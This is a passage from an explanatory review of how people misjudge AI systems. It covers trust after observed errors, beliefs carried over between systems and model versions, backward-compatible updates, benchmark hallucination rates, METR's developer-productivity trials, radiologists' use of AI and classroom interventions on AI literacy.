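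A more recent experiment found a weaker reaction to AI errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

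If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the ten examples and cared only about average earnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Every group bid less, perhaps because participants had to write the tool's instructions and doubted they could do it well. But four extra failures lowered bids by only 6 cents instead of 20. This looks more like the slow updating in the study of grammar, travel and image tasks than a sudden loss of trust.

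Failures on simple diagrams also did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones (23 versus 25 cents, p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange failures if the pattern is easy to see. In their experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily notice which ones went wrong. A parent who sees Dewey confuse car seats with baby food has no such pattern to rely on.

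Whether people trust an AI too much or too little thus depends partly on whether they can see its mistakes. Theta's users never learned which answers were wrong and accepted most of them, whereas Dewey's mistakes were obvious to any parent. But people do not always reject an AI they have seen fail. In the trivia experiment, people who repeatedly saw an AI's poor scores still rated it slightly above humans who scored equally poorly, though they were only estimating scores and did not have to decide whether to use the AI.

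*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews research in which people's early expectations shaped how they later judged a system, and those who saw its weaknesses first went on to underestimate it. Underestimation can be hard to correct because someone who has stopped using an AI won't see the answers it would have got right, whereas someone who trusts it too much keeps using it and may eventually notice a mistake.

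## How knowledge of other systems and earlier versions misleads

Someone who has used one chatbot expects the next to work in much the same way, and someone who has built AI systems may have more detailed expectations. A carried-over belief is one that a person forms about one system, or an earlier version of it, and applies to another without checking. It is a misconception only if the new system differs in that respect. Carried-over beliefs may explain why AI experts scored lower on the quiz than laypeople among participants who received familiarization in the surveillance experiment. Laypeople also carry beliefs over, for example when a company replaces the model in an app they already use.

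### Recognizing a familiar kind of system

An engineer who has worked with image classifiers for years may misread a chatbot's claim to be "90% sure" of its answer to a legal question. When one of her classifiers reports 90% confidence, the figure comes from probabilities that the model calculated, and she has checked that such answers are right about nine times in ten. She may assume that the chatbot's figure means the same thing and see no reason to test it. But the chatbot generated the figure in the same way as the rest of its reply, and the answers it labels "90% sure" may be right far less often.

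A layperson might believe the figure too, but the engineer has a better reason to believe it, which may make her less likely to check it. Her knowledge of classifiers is correct, and her only mistake is applying it to the chatbot.

Chess experiments show how a familiar idea can stop experts from noticing a better one. In a study published in 2008, the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players positions that they could win either by a well-known sequence of moves or by a shorter, less familiar one. Players who spotted the well-known sequence tended to miss the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept returning to the squares involved in the first sequence. An expert who thinks she has looked for differences in a new AI system may likewise have looked mostly at what it shares with the old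 one.

Psychologists call it negative transfer when something learned in one task makes a person worse at another. Charles Osgood concluded in 1949 that transfer does the most harm when the new situation resembles the old one but calls for a different response. By this rule, a slightly changed system can mislead users more than an unfamiliar one.

In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, then a new version of the 737. The pilots noticed vibration and smoke, and mistakenly shut down the right engine. The left engine failed as they approached the airport, and the plane crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. According to the official investigation, the captain thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, and that the cabin's air came from the right engine. This reasoning would have worked fairly well on other aircraft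 he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air. The gauges showed strong vibration in the left engine, but neither pilot took in the reading. Many pilots distrusted such gauges because older ones had been unreliable.

Bad luck was one of several causes of the crash. The smoke and vibration eased when the pilots throttled back the right engine, which seemed to confirm their choice. A belief carried over from another AI system or an earlier version can similarly persist if the new system happens to give a few good answers early on.

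People also carry over general trust from one machine to another. Keller and Rice reported in 2010 that when participants monitored more than one gauge, each with its own automated aid, an unreliable aid made them rely less on a reliable one beside it. Richardson and colleagues similarly found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In the reliance rule, a person's experience with one machine changes b, their estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, for another machine. This is reasonable if both machines depend on the same sensor or underlying model, since they may fail together, but not if they only share a control panel.

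### Numbers without an explanation

Knowledge of AI can also affect how people interpret information about what a system is doing. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes early signs of this from a case study. People familiar with the technical side of computing differed from others in how understandable they found an AI's explanations and how confident they were in them.

Ehsan and Riedl (2021) report in *Explainability Pitfalls* on a larger comparison from *The Who in XAI*, a study of explainable AI (XAI) they carried out with Samir Passi and others. Participants with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically but "thought out loud" differently. One gave reasons in plain English, another used plain English without reasons, and the third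 displayed only numbers.

The numbers were Q-values, which are common in reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. A Q-value estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run. If moving left had a value of 2 and moving right a value of 7, the robot would normally move right. But a viewer could not tell from the numbers whether it was avoiding lava or heading for food. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

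Both groups took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. Participants with an AI background associated them with logical, algorithmic thinking, and one felt that math had "an aura of intelligence". This group found the robot with the numbers the hardest to understand but judged it more intelligent. Many also expected to be able to act on the numbers later, although they could not yet make sense of them. Participants without an AI background thought the robot must be clever because the numbers were so cryptic.

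All three robots did the same things, so their behaviour supported neither conclusion. The AI group seems to have carried over a belief from engineering. Engineers routinely use internal numbers to find faults in their own systems, but they know what each of those numbers means. Ehsan and Riedl attribute the reactions to mental shortcuts and did not test whether they came from experience with particular systems. They also describe the result as over-trust, which goes slightly beyond the evidence, because participants gave their impressions of videos and never had to decide whether to rely on a robot.

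AI experts can misread even tools made for them. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to study how they use software that shows how a model's inputs affect its predictions. The data scientists trusted these tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe the tools' charts. Because data scientists read charts every day, they may assume they don't need instructions for one that looks familiar. The study is good evidence that expertise doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it cannot establish that expertise causes them because it did not compare data scientists with laypeople.

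The evidence on experts' beliefs about language models is thinner. Lin's taxonomy covers researchers' misconceptions too, but it contains no measurements.

### When an update moves the errors

The old and new systems can also be two versions of the same product. This affects laypeople as much as AI experts, and both groups can easily overlook the change because the product's name and appearance may stay the same.

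*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital, so that she can enrol them in a costly support program. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate, so it makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but it makes them on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks.

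The earlier worked example can show how much harm this might do. The person is right on 80% of each type of case, and has learned to accept the AI's answers on type A and do type B herself. Suppose the developer could release either of two updates.

| Version | Type A correct | Type B correct | AI alone | Team, with her old beliefs | Team, after she relearns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 55% | 75% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
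| Update 1 | 75% | 97% | 86% | 77.5% | 88.5% |
| Update 2 | 97% | 63% | 80% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Update 1 makes the AI 11 points more accurate but the team 10 points less accurate, because the person working with it still accepts its answers on type A, where it is now worse than she is, and still does type B herself, where it is now much better. If she relearned where it fails, the team would reach 88.5% accuracy. Update 2 leaves the AI less accurate than Update 1 does, but the team reaches 88.5% immediately because her old beliefs about the AI still lead to the right decisions.

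Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and a score of 0 means it gets wrong every case the old version got right. In 200 cases from the example, 100 of each type, the old version gets 95 + 55 = 150 right. If Update 1 gets 20 of these 150 wrong, all type A, its score is 130 ÷ 150, or about 0.87. If Update 2 gets all 150 right, its score is 1.

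The score of 0.87 does not depend on which cases the 20 new errors fall on. If they were all on type B cases, the team would lose nothing, since she does those cases herself. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with one person's mental model. An update is "locally compatible" if it stays right on every case where she trusts the AI and the old version was right. This measure is closer to what determines the team's result, but a developer with many users can seldom track what each of them believes, so the general score is a practical substitute.

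### Testing an incompatible update

Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game to test whether a more accurate AI can make real people do worse. Workers judged 150 objects with an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

For one group, Marvin kept failing on the same combination of features. For a second, the combination narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so the update added no new errors. For a third, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Bansal and colleagues compared all three groups with workers who received no update.

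Workers who received the incompatible update scored lower than those who kept the earlier, less accurate version of Marvin. Their scores fell when the update arrived and levelled off again as they learned the new pattern. Compatible updates raised scores.

The payoffs help explain the difference. After the compatible update, a worker with outdated beliefs would press "compute" for large blue squares that Marvin now got right, earning nothing instead of 4 cents for each. After the incompatible update, she would accept wrong recommendations and lose 16 cents each time. With a smaller penalty for mistakes, the more accurate Marvin might have been worth having from the start.

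In other ways, the game was easier than real work. Workers saw the result of each choice immediately and could start relearning within a few rounds. The doctor would have to wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back. If she enrolled the patient in the support program and he stayed well, she would not know whether the model had been wrong or the program had worked.

### Training a model to avoid new errors

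Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible updates are when developers only retrain a model on more data. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000 and averaged the results over 500 runs. The classifiers predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would fail to repay. The extra data improved every classifier, but the new versions were wrong on 24% to 60% of the cases the old ones had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40).

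The lowest score, for one of the hospital models, is hard to interpret. If the old model had been right on 80% of cases, a score of 0.40 would mean the new one was right on at most 52%. The researchers measured improvement by how well each model ranked patients by risk, and a model can get better at ranking while its yes-or-no answers get worse. The increase from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a much bigger change than many updates make. Still, the other five scores were between 0.53 and 0.76, so better performance did not guarantee compatibility.

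Their remedy is to change what the training procedure penalizes. Training normally minimizes a loss, L, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the right answer. It takes no account of what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = L + λ_c × D

The dissonance, D, equals L on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ_c, which is unrelated to the λ in the reliance rule. If λ_c is 1, a mistake counts double when the old version got that case right. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3 if the old version was wrong and about 4.6 if it was right.

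Another method trains the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. This also teaches it the old model's mistakes, so a variant imitates the old model only where it was right.

In simulated updates for the same three tasks, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point, further gains reduced accuracy more. The penalty is therefore most useful for choosing between models of similar accuracy. A hospital would have good reason to accept a much more accurate model that made some new errors, provided that doctors learned where those errors were. Bansal and colleagues suggest that explaining what has changed could help with this, and that a more compatible update would leave users less to relearn.

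### Recent language models

A new version of a language model can also be better overall but worse at particular tasks. Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the March version on some tests, and a June update fixed this, according to *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was reported to score six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index but about 45 points lower on its test of work tasks from 44 occupations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That test uses Elo ratings, which are based on comparing models' work in pairs. With a 45-point gap, judges would be expected to prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time.

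The quality of some work is also a matter of taste. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new models' writing as more direct and specific. Every, a 30-person company, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work and called it "a real step back for writing". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes this verdict alongside praise from people who use the model for mathematics and other hard problems. A mathematician and an editor with the same experience of the previous version could therefore need to change their expectations in opposite directions.

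Differences in how often models guess are especially likely to mislead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model can answer or admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

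In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's models had far lower rates, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A user who moved from Argon to Astra and expected it to admit ignorance as readily would be badly mistaken.

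Earlier models from the same companies would also have been a poor guide. The older figures below come from the September report on GPT-6 Astra, an April report by Artificial Analysis (2026) and, for Gemini 3 Pro, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

| Company | Earlier models | Models in October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 92%; GPT-6 Astra: 51% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
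| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88%; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |

In April, an AI expert could have correctly told colleagues that Anthropic's leading model guessed less often than Google's. By October, Google's leading model guessed less often than Anthropic's. Anyone who had tested Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that Google's models almost always guess would have been even more wrong.

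Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so small differences between the two columns may not mean much. The revision is unlikely to explain the large ones, because a model's hallucination rate excludes questions it answers correctly, and removing those questions doesn't change the rate.

These rates do not give the share of all answers that are wrong, but the firm's other results make it possible to estimate that. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. If r is the share it gets right, g its hallucination rate and s its net score, all written as fractions, then

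s = r − g(1 − r), so r = (s + g)/(1 + g).

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. The formula implies that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus gets more questions right overall, but each answer it gives is less likely to be right. Leaving out partial answers, about 79% of its answers are right, compared with about 93% of Carbon's. At the assembly-line game's threshold of 80%, a player should accept Carbon's answers and reject Opus's, which fall just short.

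This undermines two beliefs that a user could easily carry over from other models. One is that a model that knows more will also guess less. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57%, but guessed on 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The other is that an answer suggests the model knows, because otherwise it would have said it didn't. This inference is sound only if the model rarely guesses.

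The questions are hard, and the test measures recall, so a chatbot that can search the web may do much better on everyday questions. The rates also don't directly measure performance on tasks such as writing code.

### When earlier knowledge helps

Carrying beliefs over is often sensible, since nobody can test every feature of every new system. Under Osgood's rule, earlier learning helps when the new situation looks like the old one and calls for the same response. The workers whose Marvin received a compatible update benefited from what they already knew about its errors.

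Knowledge of how a type of system works usually stays accurate longer than knowledge of which questions one version gets wrong. For example, someone who knows that one chatbot's parameters stay fixed during use will usually be right to assume the same about the next, but a figure for how often a particular model guesses can be out of date within months. Knowledge of how AI systems work may be why AI experts outscored laypeople in the surveillance experiment's control group, if that difference was not due to chance.

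Earlier beliefs also do less harm when people can see how the new system performs. Suppose the person in the worked example has received Update 1 but still expects the AI to be right on 95% of type A cases. In 20 such cases she expects one mistake, but on average there will be five. If the AI were still 95% accurate, it would make five or more mistakes less than 0.3% of the time, so checking 20 cases could be enough for her to notice the change. If she never finds out which answers were wrong, seeing more cases won't help her notice it.

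More expertise may help as well. In a related set of chess experiments, Bilalić and colleagues found that familiar solutions kept even experts from seeing better ones, but that the effect was weaker in more expert players. If this also holds for AI, a student who has taken one machine-learning course might be more easily misled than an engineer who has worked with many kinds of systems.

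## How experts misjudge what AI adds to their work

People who have done a job for years can misjudge whether an AI system helps them with it. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked more slowly when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The programmers were experts in the task. METR also asked experts in AI to predict the result, and their predictions were even further off.

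### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

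The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could use AI as little as they liked.

| Whose estimate | Expertise | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|---|
| 54 machine-learning specialists, beforehand | AI experts | 38% less |
| 34 economists, beforehand | Economics | 39% less |
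| The developers, beforehand | Task experts | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | Task experts | 20% less |
| Measured result | | 19% more |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and later thought they had needed about 80. The measured effect corresponds to 119 minutes. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the real slowdown may have been slight, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the roughly 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

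The experts' forecasts correlated fairly well with the time tasks actually took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged what AI would contribute.

The machine-learning specialists came from leading AI companies and universities. They received a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for an accurate forecast, yet they did no better than the economists. Their optimism had some basis, since earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% faster in one case and 56% faster in another, where they wrote a simple web server from scratch. Forecasters who relied on such results would have assumed that AI helps as much with large old programs as with small new ones.

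### Why the developers didn't notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some support for five. Four of them concern the work and the tool:

- The developers already knew the code so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge, for example that an odd-looking line must stay because older data depends on it.

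The fifth is the developers' over-optimism. They were free to stop using the AI at any time, and a developer who noticed that it was slowing her down would presumably have done so. The trial documents the optimism well, but the claim that it led to overuse is an inference. Several developers also said that taking part in the trial had led them to use AI in unproductive ways.

These developers had to write prompts, wait, and check the output, but the reliance rule doesn't count the time and effort this takes. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on tasks where they could use AI. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the result and did the work himself. Someone who overlooks this time and effort will use AI too often even if she knows exactly how often it is right.

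Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, said in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that their work does not fully explain why the developers misjudged AI's effect on their work. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task twice. The average developer completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours. When tasks are so few and so varied, a developer can easily miss a difference of about 20 minutes on a two-hour task.

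People may also mistake easier work for faster work. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing. Some said the work took less effort. A developer who values the ease could reasonably keep using the AI, though she would still be wrong about how long the work takes.

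### "AI slows experts down" goes out of date

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers now needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the new developers needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

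METR thinks the true gains were probably larger because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

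This argument depends partly on the developers' own expectations, which the first trial had shown to be unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the new data, gives those expectations a little support. It estimated a 12% time saving on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, but did not calculate how uncertain these figures are. If they are roughly right, developers had some idea of where AI would help, but this is not nearly enough evidence that the missing tasks would have produced huge gains.

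Some readers mistook the speedup in the update for a slowdown, because METR had written of "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's result as "essentially unchanged", apparently because of this misreading, though the estimate had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, a trade article from mid-2026, cites the 19% slowdown without mentioning the newer result.

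One trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. By 2026, the belief that it slows them down was probably a misconception about the newer tools, including for some of the same programmers on the same projects. A manager who learned about the trial and kept her team away from coding agents for the next year may have replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. Becker and colleagues had warned from the start that their result did not apply to most programmers or to future systems.

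### How large are the gains now?

METR has since tried other methods, because people who run several AI agents at once find it hard to say how long any one task took. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of work with the coding agent Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long the tasks would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In January 2026, seven METR employees worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast as that estimate.

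The researcher who ran the analysis regards these figures as a rough upper limit. People choose tasks that suit the agent, and they do some work they would otherwise have skipped. The agent also helps with only part of the day. An employee who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, so she is 2.5 times as productive overall.

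Users' own estimates are also high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI can save hours on work that adds almost no value, such as making an attractive chart that nobody needs.

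METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have led them to correct their estimates, or to overcorrect. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. AI probably speeds up many programmers now, but their own estimates are poor evidence of how much.

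A programmer may also be right that she writes code faster with AI and still overestimate how much this adds to her company's output. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the companies produced 30% more code after introducing AI agents, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average wait for colleagues to review and merge a change rose from about 7 days to 10.5. Chen and Stratton's data come from work records, which do not show whether programmers noticed the delay.

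### Radiologists who got too little from AI

While the developers expected too much of AI, task experts can make too little use of it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

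By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. Yet on average, the radiologists were no more accurate with its estimates than without them. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

The radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's estimates, which made them more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its estimate as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same image.

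Suppose one in five patients has pneumonia, which makes the odds 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by four and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI has picked up only the same shadow and also gives 50%. Its estimate adds nothing, so she should stay at 50%. If she counts it as new evidence, she multiplies by four again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%.

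For another patient, the radiologist's estimate is again 50%, but the AI has detected a sign she missed. This sign should multiply her odds by 16, raising her estimate to 94%. If she gives it half its proper weight, she multiplies her odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and her estimate rises to 80%.

A radiologist who underweights the AI wastes part of its information but still adjusts her assessment in the right direction. If she counts evidence she shares with the AI twice, she may change her assessment when she should not. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only underweight an AI still benefit from it, whereas people who double-count shared evidence can end up worse off. They calculate that, when radiologists make both errors, a hospital should leave most decisions either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

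It is unclear whether these errors count as misconceptions. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists wrongly believe that the AI is inaccurate or understand it well but combine the probabilities badly. In Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring describes a related experiment in which fact-checkers also gave an AI too little influence, but mainly because they overrated their own information. In the reliance rule, the radiologists acted as if b were too low and the fact-checkers as if a were too high. Telling the fact-checkers how accurate the AI is might therefore do little good.

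Radiologists may rely on an AI more as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned to trust a good tool, or stopped checking it. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but the radiologists' growing agreement with the AI does not show that their diagnoses became more accurate.

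### AI literacy and self-assessment

AI literacy may not help task experts judge AI more accurately. In one study of a related skill, judging one's own results, people with more AI literacy were less accurate. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants could earn extra money by assessing their performance accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. They typically thought they had solved about 17 problems correctly but had solved about 13, according to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*.

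People with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people produced similar results. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

The finding is a correlation and may have other explanations. AI literacy questionnaires often ask people to rate their own knowledge, and someone who rates herself generously there may also do so on the logic test, whatever she knows about AI. High scorers on these questionnaires are also not necessarily AI experts, so the result may not hold for machine-learning engineers.

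It is also unclear what participants misjudged. Someone who copies the chatbot's answers and guesses that 17 are right is mostly estimating the chatbot's accuracy. The same guess could be too low with a newer model that solves nearly every problem.

People sometimes underestimate their performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in which participants in every condition slightly underestimated their scores on a six-question final test. The average error was 0.9 questions in the group without AI and 0.5 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant, but the differences between conditions could be due to chance. People who are too confident about work they do with an AI may still underestimate how well they do on a different kind of test.

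### When AI experts and the public disagree

Surveys often find that AI experts are more optimistic about AI than other people are. This gap does not by itself show that the public is ignorant or that experts are blind to risk. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and about 1,100 members of the German public to rate statements about what AI will do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100.

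| Average rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | 25 | 13 |
| Personally risky | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Positive overall | −4 | −20 |

Usefulness influenced both groups' overall verdicts more than risk did, about three times as much among the experts and twice as much among the public. The differences between the groups were small compared with the variation within them, and both largely agreed on which developments were more likely than others (a correlation of 0.73).

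The experts expected more from AI in some areas, but they thought it less likely than the public did that AI would independently write scientific articles (19 versus 44) and much less likely that it would destroy humanity (−76 versus −20).

These numbers don't show which group is mistaken, because the statements are ten-year forecasts and the ten years are not yet up. METR could score the machine-learning specialists' forecast only because it then measured how long the tasks took. The forecast was off by 57 percentage points. An AI expert's forecast deserves attention, but it cannot be used to determine whether other people's forecasts are correct.

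The gap may be due to differences other than knowledge of AI. The experts were younger than the public (median age 36.5, compared with 51) and more often men (78%, compared with 48%). They answered in English, while the public answered in German.

The ratings of risk and value may have no single right answer. People who agree on exactly what AI will do can still disagree about whether it is good. The survey also asked about the risk "for yourself personally", which depends on each person's circumstances. Experts gave the statement that AI threatens "my professional future" an average risk rating of −13, while the public gave it +15. An AI researcher and an office clerk who gave those answers could both be right about their own jobs.

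## Teaching people about AI before they work with it

People often learn little about how AI works by using it, so schools, employers and AI companies try to explain it beforehand. They use general lessons, short warnings, and documents about a particular system, each of which can correct a different false belief.

| Instruction | False belief it can correct | How it should change reliance |
|---|---|---|
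| General lesson on how AI works | A chatbot looks its answers up | The user stops treating a precise answer as proof that a record exists, and checks more |
| Short warning | The AI is nearly always right | She lowers her estimate of its accuracy (b in the reliance rule), either for every answer or for a kind that the warning names |
| Document about one system | This AI fails where the last one did | She raises her estimate for some cases and lowers it for others |

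Instruction about AI can fail because the learner does not adopt the new belief, or because she adopts it but still makes decisions as before. An experiment that ends with a quiz can detect only the first failure.

### A workshop for pupils

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop on pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. Then, in small groups, they read a prompt (the request a user types), predicted whether it would get a good answer, tried it on a model and revised it if necessary.

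Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. The researchers had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
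| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop targeted the belief that a fluent answer must be sufficient. Pupils who gave up that belief could not only reject the answer but also supply the missing information, much as the *StarCraft* players moved enemies to where their AI helper would succeed. Rewriting a prompt takes some skill, though. Pupils without the workshop scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they kept it, probably because they left out something the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils did not score lower when they replaced a complete prompt.

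The gain in scores was only about one point, and it may not all be due to the workshop. The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The analysis allowed for each pupil solving several problems but apparently not for classmates resembling each other, so the p-values are probably too low. The pupils had also practised the same kinds of judgements that the researchers later measured, although on other subjects. Such practice is sensible teaching, but a lecture on how language models work might achieve much less.

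### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had US adults play a roughly 15-minute game as a language model in training. Players first predict the next piece of a text, then imitate examples of good answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable replies people would prefer. A wrong choice raises their "loss", as it would for a real model.

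The game could correct the belief that a chatbot is a neutral adviser. A player who has earned points for choosing the more appealing reply may be slower to assume that a chatbot's warmth is sincere. A control group watched a video on the history of AI instead of playing.

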